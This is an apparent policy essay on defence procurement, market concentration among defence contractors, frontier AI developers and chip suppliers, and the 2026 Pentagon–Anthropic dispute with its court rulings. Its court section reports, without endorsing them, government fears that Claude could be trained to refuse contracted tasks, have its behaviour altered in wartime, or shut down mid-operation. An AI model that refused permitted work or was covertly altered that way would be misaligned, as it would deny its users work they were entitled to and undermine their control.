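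For decades the government used agreements called "other transactions" mainly for research and prototypes. The defence act for fiscal year 2016 let the Pentagon move from a successful prototype to full production without another competition. The Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, the Defense Innovation Unit, began pairing this power with a process in which officials describe a problem and companies pitch solutions. The pitches count as competition, so a company that wins a small prototype agreement may later receive a large production agreement without competing again.

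The Pentagon's use of other transactions grew from about 1,700 awards in 2019 to 7,400 agreements worth $18 billion in 2024. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software. The department has also used them for frontier AI. OpenAI's first large Pentagon award, announced in June 2025 and worth up to $200 million, was a prototype other transaction.

The department has not kept good records of these agreements. Its inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many it had, what they were worth or which had moved into production. GAO found in September 2025 that the data were still poor. Congress receives a yearly list that is not public, and the agreements do not appear in the main public database of government contracts. Frank Kendall, who ran the Pentagon's purchasing under President Obama and encouraged the agreements in some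 cases, warns that a badly written agreement can make it very hard to hold a company to account.

Supporters say the Pentagon had little choice. Lauren Dailey, the official who worked out how the Defense Innovation Unit could use the 2016 law, said that in Silicon Valley the Pentagon is not even an important minority buyer. A company with plenty of other customers can refuse to rebuild its accounting system for one of them. Audit rules reduce competition if they keep such companies away.

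This is a good argument for exempting a supplier while it still has rivals. It is weaker once the military depends on that supplier, yet none of the exemptions ends at that point. An AI developer could start as one of several companies with competing prototypes and become the only one whose model works with the Pentagon's systems, without ever having to certify its costs.

Congress may tighten some of these rules. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists a proposal to report other transactions publicly in the same way as contracts. POGO (2026) reported in September that the House had passed its version of the bill 216 to 212 and that the two chambers were about to negotiate a final text.

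### TransDigm's spare parts

TransDigm buys companies that are the only makers of particular aircraft parts. Members of Congress asked the Pentagon's inspector general to find out whether TransDigm was overcharging the military.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc*, published in February 2019, examined 47 parts that the Army and the Defense Logistics Agency bought between January 2015 and January 2017. The auditors treated any profit above 15% of cost as excessive, and 46 of the 47 parts exceeded that. The excess was $16.1 million out of $26.2 million in sales, according to a summary from the same office. With the 15% threshold, these figures imply that the parts cost just under $9 million to make, about a third of what the Pentagon paid.

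The contracting officers had followed the rules. Under those rules, they were to judge the price of most small purchases by methods such as comparing it with earlier prices, which is little help if the earlier prices were also too high. They accepted the prices of eight parts as the "best obtainable", and at least five officers said they needed a part so urgently that they had to pay whatever TransDigm asked.

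A second audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021), covered January 2017 to June 2019. Bloomberg Law's *TransDigm Faulted at Pentagon for $21 Million in Excess Profits* (2021) reported that 150 of the 152 contracts had unfair prices, with $20.8 million in excess profit on 105 parts. According to Defense News' *Pentagon watchdog* (2021), the inspector general noted that for 23 years audits had been finding excess profits on contracts without competition.

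BNN Bloomberg's *Pentagon seeks refunds as pressure piles on spare parts maker TransDigm* reports TransDigm's complaint that the auditors measured profit as a percentage of cost instead of revenue. The choice does make the percentages larger, but it doesn't change what the Pentagon pays. A part that costs TransDigm $100 and sells for $300 has a profit of 200% by the auditors' measure and 67% by TransDigm's.

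A better objection is that TransDigm broke no law. Inside Government Contracts' *When Compliance Is Not Enough* (2019) points out that the auditors based their 15% standard partly on profit limits for three types of contract, none of them fixed-price. Fixed-price suppliers bear more risk and can reasonably expect a higher profit, perhaps 20% or 25%, but the added risk hardly justifies 200%.

The main cause was that the officers negotiating prices had no legal right to demand TransDigm's cost data. TransDigm gave the data to the inspector general's auditors but had not given it to the officers. An official from the inspector general's office told Congress that the officers could not compel a supplier to provide uncertified data, Federal News Network reported. Even after the first audit, the government could only ask for a voluntary refund. TransDigm eventually repaid the $16.1 million, according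 to Bloomberg Law's *DEFENSE BRIEFING* (2022), and the Pentagon then asked for a second refund.

A higher threshold for certified data will make little difference to such purchases because most were already far below the old one. BNN Bloomberg reported 4,697 contract actions with TransDigm worth $634.7 million between October 2014 and April 2019, an average of about $135,000 each. But the change will exempt many larger purchases that the old threshold covered. An official negotiating a $7 million order with the only maker of a part can still ask for the company's costs, but can no longer insist on certified data.

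TransDigm had its opportunity because there were no other suppliers, but its acquisitions did not reduce the number of suppliers. When a company buys the only maker of a valve, the valve still has one maker and the HHI for that valve stays at 1, but the new owner may be more willing to use the monopoly. Regulators who look only for mergers between competitors would miss this.

Both versions of the 2027 defence bill would require suppliers to report large price increases. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter to Retain NDAA Sections 821 of S. 4784* (2026), four groups that campaign on government spending and taxes urged Congress to keep this requirement. Officials would learn of a large price increase, but they would still need the supplier's costs to judge whether it was fair.

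### Raytheon's false figures

Raytheon was legally required to disclose its costs and gave false information. In October 2024 the Justice Department announced that the company would pay $428 million to settle civil claims, mainly over its failure to provide truthful certified data on many contracts between 2009 and 2020. Raytheon admitted that it had misrepresented its labour and material costs and earned more profit than it had negotiated. It also admitted billing the Pentagon twice for the same costs on one contract.

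In a related criminal case, Raytheon admitted deceiving the Pentagon over two contracts, one for Patriot air-defence missiles and one for operating a radar. The Pentagon had overpaid by about $111 million. Raytheon agreed to a criminal penalty of about $147 million and three years under an independent monitor, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if it kept to the deal. Including separate cases over bribery and arms exports, the company's total bill was more than $950 million.

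In this case, the government had a legal right to the data, and the law let it recover much more than it could ask of TransDigm. But the process was slow, and the first false figures were about 15 years old by the time of the settlement. More auditors might have found them sooner, but a company that hides a document can deceive even a well-staffed agency. The settlement also resolved a lawsuit by a former Raytheon employee, and an insider may be better placed than an auditor to know that a document is missing.

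The Pentagon had to rely on Raytheon's own figures because it could not ask a second company to bid for the same missile system. The government can bar a dishonest company from new contracts, but barring Raytheon would have left the Army without the maker of its main air-defence system. Raytheon was already the main contractor for Patriot before the 1990s mergers, so the mergers did not create this dependence.

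### The F-35's missing records

The F-35 is a fighter aircraft built by Lockheed Martin, which beat Boeing for the contract in 2001. The Pentagon did not buy the rights to much of the technical data, such as detailed designs and repair instructions, it would need to maintain the aircraft without Lockheed Martin's help. It was following the then-popular approach of giving one company responsibility for a weapon throughout its life. In 2023 Kendall, by then secretary of the Air Force, called the decision a serious mistake that had created a perpetual monopoly. GAO reported the same year that military repair depots were behind schedule and that the services still lacked technical data they needed to do more of the work themselves.

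The government also lost track of its own property. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in March 2019 that Lockheed Martin and its subcontractors held the only records of the F-35 programme's government-owned property. The company counted 3.45 million items worth $2.1 billion, but officials had no records of their own to check this against. In May 2023 GAO found that contractors had lost more than a million spare parts since 2018, worth over $85 million. The programme office had reviewed less than 2% of the losses.

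These two failures had different causes. The Pentagon lacked the legal right to the technical data, and it gave up its best chance to get that right when two companies still badly wanted the contract. The missing property records were mainly a failure of staffing and management, which a second fighter maker would not have fixed. The government owned the parts and could have counted them, but the inspector general found that the programme had gone more than 16 years without appointing people to do so and holding them responsible.

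The House version of the 2027 bill would give the government broad rights by default to technical data and software under its contracts, so it could let another company do the repairs. According to Field, the Senate's version leaves out commercial products, so it would probably not cover most AI models.

### Whether fewer suppliers are easier to audit

Auditors sometimes find it easier to deal with fewer companies. Resident staff can learn one company's accounting system thoroughly, and the Pentagon can station more of them at each of five large contractors than at each of fifty small ones. A large company is also more likely to have good records. If the government's only aim were to confirm that its suppliers follow the accounting rules, consolidation might help.

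Auditors' work depends more on the number and complexity of contracts than on the number of companies, and mergers can make the accounts harder to interpret. Even GAO could not isolate the effect of mergers on contract prices. When a contractor buys one of its suppliers, auditors also lose useful evidence about prices. An independent radar maker's quote shows what it was willing to sell the radar for, but the company partly chooses the price that one of its divisions charges another.

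An audit also cannot easily show what a more efficient company would have charged. Suppose the only maker of a rocket spends $200 million on each launch and reports every dollar honestly. Auditors would approve the bill, and nobody would learn that a competitor could do it for $60 million. The Pentagon's actual launch costs came down only when a new competitor, SpaceX, entered the market. Cost data are therefore a poor substitute for competition, though they are of some use when there is none.

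The government also has to be able to act on what auditors find, which is harder when it cannot threaten to buy elsewhere. The inspector general produced detailed figures on TransDigm, but they led to requests for voluntary refunds. Raytheon's case shows that audits can still be useful without a competing supplier, because the government can recover money under strong laws. But it then depends much more on having legal powers and being willing to use them.

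The three cases are poor evidence that the 1990s mergers themselves weakened audits. TransDigm bought existing monopolies, Raytheon already made the Patriot, and the F-35 contract followed a real competition. In each case the Pentagon depended on one supplier because it had already built its forces around a particular product. Such dependence can arise even in an industry with many companies, though consolidation makes it worse by leaving fewer alternatives the next time the government can choose a supplier.

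The best time to demand technical data and audit rights is before choosing a supplier. In 2001 the Pentagon could have asked both Lockheed Martin and Boeing for them, and either company would have risked losing an enormous contract by refusing. A government that plans to build its systems around one developer's AI model has similar leverage until it signs a contract.

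## How far frontier AI developers resemble the defence primes

The companies that train the most capable AI models are about as few as the big defence contractors were in 2000, but they earn most of their money from businesses and the public, so the Pentagon has much less power over them as a customer. It has other powers, and in 2026 it used some of them against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

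### The leading developers

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest models on the market. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked Google's newest model third in "Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon" (November 2026), behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier, a different Google model had ranked first. xAI and Meta also train large models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the American leaders.

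A lead of only a few months limits what the leading developers can charge, because many customers would accept a slightly older model if it were much cheaper. The Pentagon benefits less from this than other customers do, since officials are unlikely to run Chinese models on classified networks.

Training costs keep the number of leaders small. A developer has to pay for training before it has any customers, and the cost is the same however many it finds. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $50 billion ("OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating..."). A $1 billion run would use 2% of that, while a start-up with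 annual sales of $500 million would have to spend two years' revenue on it.

Even OpenAI depends on investors. The Next Web (November 2026) reported in "OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen" that the company had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A newcomer would need investors willing to fund similar losses without similar revenue.

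Defence companies had high fixed costs too, but they merged because their orders were falling, whereas demand for AI is growing. If the number of AI developers falls, it will more likely be because the weaker ones run out of money or stop trying to compete at the frontier. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that trained its own large models, and paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection survived but stopped competing at the frontier. Britain's competition authority decided that the deal counted as a merger and then allowed it. Antitrust authorities can stop a merger, as they did when Lockheed Martin tried to buy Northrop Grumman, but they cannot make a company keep developing frontier models.

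### How concentrated the market is

The answer depends heavily on which market one measures. The HHIs in this table are only illustrations, because most of the shares are assumptions.

| Market | Shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training, counting the three leaders | One-third each (assumed) | 0.33 |
| Frontier training, adding xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers | One-eighth each (assumed) | 0.13 |
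| Business spending on access to models, 2025 | 40%, 27% and 21%, with the rest spread thinly | 0.28 |
| Frontier models on the Pentagon's classified networks, early 2026 | One developer | 1 |
| The same networks, if four developers shared the work | One-quarter each (assumed) | 0.25 |

The figures for business spending are estimates for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in that order, from a December 2025 report by Menlo Ventures. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and this market can change a lot in a year. Reported revenue would be a better basis for comparison, but the companies count it differently. News organisations put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion in September 2026. Axios then explained in "OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported" (October 2026) that the $70 billion figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic's figures do.

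The classified market was the most concentrated, although many companies could have supplied it. News reports in February 2026 described Claude as the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. A company needs security clearance to work on those networks, and Anthropic's took 18 months. A government can therefore have very few suppliers to choose from in the market that matters most to it, even when businesses have many.

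Mergers between the leading AI developers would face a stricter test than the defence mergers did. Under guidelines from December 2023, which the heads of the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division kept in February 2025, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 0.01 to a level above 0.18. Using Menlo's market share figures, combining OpenAI with Google's AI business would raise the HHI by 2 × 0.27 × 0.21, or 0.11. That is about five times the rise expected in the HHI for guided missiles when Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta. The companies could still try to rebut the presumption, and the agencies could decide not to sue.

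### Whether the government is encouraging concentration

In 1993 the Pentagon told defence contractors that there should be fewer of them and offered to pay part of the cost of merging. The US government currently has no equivalent policy for AI developers. Some people have proposed a single national AI project, but the Pentagon has so far divided its AI work among several companies.

| Date | Companies | Agreement |
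|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Prototype agreement worth up to $200 million |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google and xAI | Up to $200 million each |
| December 2025 | Google, with xAI and OpenAI following | Models for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI service |
| Spring 2026 | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX, Reflection AI and others | Use of their AI on classified networks |

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the public knows little about the terms of the classified agreements. But the agreements clearly increased the number of suppliers, and one of them, Reflection AI, is relatively new. Its inclusion is a mixed sign for competition because Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, is a partner at one of the investment firms backing Reflection and led the firm's investment. A government that chooses suppliers for their political connections could have several suppliers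 without having the best ones.

Civilian agencies have also spread their business among several companies. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies access to its models for $1, and Google soon offered its own for 47 cents. In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed agreements with 24 organisations for its Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research. President Trump announced OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project at the White House in January 2025, but OpenAI and its partners planned to finance it privately.

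Some of these policies may unintentionally favour big companies. A developer with billions from investors can afford to sell its product to agencies for $1, while a start-up that needs the revenue cannot. Agencies may then find it inconvenient to switch when the price rises. Slow security clearances favour companies that already have them, as does the Pentagon's power to move from a prototype to full production without another competition. These effects resemble the way Pentagon rules drove commercial companies out of defence work, rather than the dinner at which officials encouraged contractors to merge.

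Other policies work in the opposite direction. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-weight models and recommended giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power. It also told the FTC to review investigations begun under President Biden, in case they burdened AI innovation. Merger rules have not changed, but the administration has signalled that it may enforce competition law against AI companies less aggressively.

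Investments in AI developers by the big cloud companies, which rent out computing power, deserve more attention than a merger of the leading developers, which nobody has proposed. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. FTC staff warned in a January 2025 report that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to change cloud provider and could give the investors sensitive information about a competitor.

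A company that the Pentagon already depends on for something else can also buy an AI developer. SpaceX, which launches many of the military's satellites, bought xAI in February 2026. The purchase did not change the HHI for AI models, because SpaceX did not make any. But if the Pentagon had a dispute with the combined company over AI, it would also have to consider its reliance on the company's rockets.

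In December 2024, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, introduced the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act to keep the Pentagon from becoming dependent on a few AI suppliers. The bill would have required the department to hold competitions when it bought cloud computing or large AI models. It was aimed at companies with at least $50 million in Pentagon contracts in any of the previous five years. It would also have directed the department to favour systems that work with several suppliers' products, and barred companies from training commercial models on the department's data without permission.

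The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The defence act of December 2025 instead made it easier to approve awards without competition. The senators' approach would have been useful because it dealt with dependence before it formed. But a rule requiring competition does little once only one company's model works with the department's systems, so the compatibility provision may have been more important.

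### Khan's argument against national champions

Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, used a defence merger to argue against protecting big AI companies. In a March 2024 speech at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, she said that by letting Boeing buy McDonnell Douglas in 1997, the United States had in effect made it a national champion, a company that a government favours so that it can compete with foreign rivals. The merger left Boeing as the only American maker of large airliners. Khan argued that the lack of domestic competition contributed to slower innovation and worse quality, while Boeing was too important to the country to be allowed to fail. Two months before the speech, a panel had blown out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, and two earlier crashes of that model had killed 346 people.

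Khan contrasted Boeing with IBM and AT&T, which the government had sued under antitrust law even though they were leading American technology companies. She credited those cases with helping new industries develop. The AT&T case is a particularly good parallel because the Pentagon opposed breaking up the company, arguing that national defence relied on its unified telephone network. The court-supervised break-up went ahead in 1984, and competition in long-distance calls and equipment grew.

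Boeing is a weaker example than it seems. McDonnell Douglas was selling very few airliners by 1997, and the FTC allowed its merger with Boeing because it no longer considered the company a serious competitor. Boeing also had a strong rival in Europe's Airbus. It rushed the development of the 737 MAX because Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient aircraft, so competition may have contributed to the safety problems. Khan's point about protection is stronger, because Boeing's managers had good reason to think the government would not let the country's only maker of large airliners collapse, whatever they did.

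The main reply to Khan is that American companies need to be large to compete with China. Twelve former national security officials, including the former defence secretary Leon Panetta, made this argument in September 2021, when they asked congressional leaders to delay antitrust bills aimed at the biggest technology companies. Politico later reported that all twelve had ties to the industry. Robert Atkinson and Michael Lind argue more generally in *Big Is Beautiful* (2018) that large firms are usually more productive and do more to develop new technology than small ones.

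Size matters for training AI, but this does not show that the leading developers should combine. If two developers with equal computing power merged and used all of it for one model, they could double the size of their largest training run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used for the largest models was growing by a factor of four to five a year, which means it doubles every five or six months without a merger. The merger would therefore bring the larger run forward by about half a year, and the country would permanently have one fewer independent developer.

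That half-year could be valuable if the race with China were very close. But three American companies already lead the field without merging, and each has a strong incentive to improve its models before the other two do. The case for a national champion would be stronger if training became so expensive that only one company could afford it.

### How much buyer power the Pentagon has

The government's buyer power may have held prices down after the defence mergers, but it is much weaker in AI because government contracts are a far smaller part of a developer's business.

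According to a count by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion in one fiscal year for nine companies working on AI. Each had recently received an award from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that had. Even if all of this money had gone to OpenAI, it would have been less than 12% of the company's current annualised revenue.

| Company | Government money | Share of revenue |
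|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | All US government sales | About 70% |
| OpenAI, if it received all the money for the nine companies | $5.8 billion | 11.6% |
| OpenAI, if the Pentagon spent its whole 2025 award in a year | $200 million | 0.4% |

These are rough comparisons. The Pentagon had set the $5.8 billion aside but had not necessarily spent it, and the published figures may leave out secret contracts. OpenAI was also much smaller when it won its award. In June 2025 its annualised revenue was about $10 billion, so $200 million would have been 2%. Its other sales have since grown quickly, making the award less important to it.

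The Pentagon could become a much bigger customer if it used AI throughout the military. But to provide 70% of a company's $50 billion in annual revenue, it would have to spend $35 billion a year with that company alone, six times what it earmarked for all nine companies.

Carril and Duggan's finding that costs stayed fairly stable may not apply to AI. If two leading developers merged and raised their prices, the Pentagon would probably pay more, like every other customer, and threatening to buy less would have little effect.

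Commercial customers also protect the Pentagon from high prices. A developer that overcharged businesses would lose them to a competitor, and the Pentagon can ask for the price that businesses pay. But this protection depends on having several developers, and it doesn't cover models made specially for the military. The government would have to rely on competition among AI developers, whereas in defence its power as a buyer may have made up for a lack of competition.

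The current discounts are weak evidence of buyer power. A developer might charge a federal agency $1 because it hopes officials will get used to its product and pay much more later. Government customers are also good publicity for a company that wants to sell to banks and hospitals.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A buyer can also use its power to impose conditions other than price. The Pentagon tried to do this with Anthropic in 2026. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, and so do the court documents.)

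The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out a mostly undisputed history. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed many military activities, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic top secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

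In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without human supervision, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. Hegseth thought that a company should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. Supporters of the Pentagon add that it needs certainty about products it relies on in combat. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s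 Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

Both positions are reasonable for a buyer and a seller, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also had less control than the argument suggested. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping the Pentagon from breaking the terms.

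### The threats

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies to prioritise orders needed for national defence.

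The two threats make more sense as bargaining tactics than as assessments of Anthropic. Each gave Anthropic more reason not to refuse, but a company cannot easily be too dangerous for the government to use and also so important that the government cannot do without it. It is also unclear whether the Defense Production Act would let the government force a company to change its terms or retrain a model, rather than just deliver its existing product sooner.

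Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation but did not carry out the other threat. He said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The California case concerned a designation that Congress had created to protect military computer systems from sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also complained about the company's hostility in the press. Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and said they were "very close".

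### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws to designate it. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's order and one designation |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the other designation |
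| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Ruled that the measures were illegal retaliation |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin said that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but could not use a law against sabotage to stop contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

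The majority in Washington gave the Pentagon's judgement more weight. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority also worried that models with too many constraints might shut down during an operation, and that it rejected the claim of retaliation.

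The findings about the technology are compatible, because a developer that loses all access to a model after delivering it can still have influenced the model's behaviour through training. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they use it, but they might miss a tendency that appears only in rare situations. This risk exists with every developer, so the Pentagon's case for treating Anthropic differently depends on its view that the company's principles, or its behaviour in the dispute, made interference through training more likely.

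The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. Neither case is over. *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government planned to appeal against Lin's decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the other case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

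### What the dispute suggests about leverage

The Pentagon's ordinary leverage as a customer was not enough to change Anthropic's position. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, and Anthropic was willing to lose it. A defence prime that earned most of its revenue from the government could hardly have done the same.

The government's other powers were much more threatening. The company told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the yearly value of the agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Most of the damage would come from other companies afraid of losing their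 own government contracts. Lin therefore treated the measures as an exercise of the government's power as a sovereign, not as a buyer.

Even so, Anthropic had not given up the two restrictions by the September ruling. The threats may have had more effect on other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the Washington ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Google and OpenAI signed their classified agreements within months of the designation, but that is weak evidence of intimidation because both already wanted Pentagon business. OpenAI has also said its technology will not be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

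The government was not united either, and it is harder to punish a supplier when other parts of the government want its newest product. In April White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. In September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

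By excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon also reduced its own choice of suppliers, although it does not seem to have intended to concentrate the industry further. It could exclude the company because Google, OpenAI and others were available. If only Anthropic had offered a suitable model, Hegseth's threat to stop buying from it would have been much less credible. He would have had to accept its terms, do without the technology or try to compel the company to supply it.

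## How the precedent applies to the suppliers of AI chips

Governments have fewer alternatives among the suppliers of AI chips than among AI developers. Developers train and run their models on accelerators, chips that perform many calculations at once. Nvidia sells most accelerators, and it and its main competitors all rely on one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. No government encouraged these companies to merge, whereas the Pentagon encouraged its contractors to do so. But the US government now licenses chip exports, subsidises chip factories and owns about a tenth of Intel, and it is investigating Nvidia under antitrust law.

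### From chip designs to lithography machines

Nvidia designs accelerators but does not manufacture them. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers and relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines for the finest layers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Three other companies supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. This memory is in short supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

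| Stage | Suppliers | Share of the largest | Its margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, and cloud companies such as Google and Amazon | Nvidia: roughly 60% of AI computing power | 75% gross (quarter to October 2026) |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | TSMC: nearly all leading accelerators | 60% gross (2025) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix: more than half in 2025 | 49% operating (2025) |
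| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | ASML: all of it | 53% gross (2025) |

The margins come from the companies' own results. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, and operating margin is the share left after also subtracting research and other running costs.

Nvidia's share of computing power is Epoch AI's estimate from early 2026, and the total includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Nvidia looks more dominant by sales. It sold about $194 billion of data-centre products in the year to January 2026, while AMD sold about $17 billion in 2025, including ordinary server processors. Even a 60% share adds 0.36 (0.6²) to the HHI, which is twice the level above which American antitrust agencies presume that a significant merger is harmful.

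Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026. Its costs were $38.3 billion, so its profit was about 200% of cost, as was TransDigm's profit on the spare parts that Pentagon auditors examined. The comparison is a little unfair, because Nvidia spent years developing products that might have failed. But a competitor with the same costs could charge half as much and still make money, so something must be making it hard to compete with Nvidia.

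The government can't do much about these prices as a customer. The $5.8 billion that the Pentagon earmarked for nine AI companies would be just over 1% of Nvidia's annual sales at the current rate.

### Why so few suppliers are left

Chip fabrication is concentrated mainly because factories are so expensive. A plant for the most advanced chips costs $20 billion or more, and its owner has to keep it running near capacity to earn the money back. More than 20 companies made the most advanced chips of the early 2000s, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still try to. Most of the others stopped building leading-edge plants. Lithography also became more concentrated when Nikon and Canon left extreme ultraviolet machines to ASML. Unlike the defence contractors, these companies were in a growing market, but they could not afford to keep up.

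Software matters more in chip design. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which lets programmers use its graphics processors for general calculation and officially supports only Nvidia's chips. Researchers wrote their programs for CUDA, so later researchers bought Nvidia's chips to run them. A rival's chip can be as fast but cost more to use, because the customer has to rewrite and retest software. The Pentagon has a similar problem when it builds its forces around one company's missile.

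Nvidia's size also gives it first claim on scarce parts. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's latest filing, reports that its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. The new total equals about ten months of Nvidia's sales at the current rate. A smaller company has to find factory space and memory that Nvidia has not already reserved.

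Governments played some role in the growth of these suppliers. Taiwan's government put up about half of TSMC's original capital in 1987, and American national laboratories did early research on extreme ultraviolet lithography. But both governments wanted to create an industry and a technology, not to reduce the number of suppliers. An industry can evidently become as concentrated as defence without any official asking for it.

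### Export licences and a share of the revenue

Since 2022 the United States has required licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because the manufacturers use American technology. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The government collects the money as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. They probably take this route because the US constitution prohibits taxes on exports.

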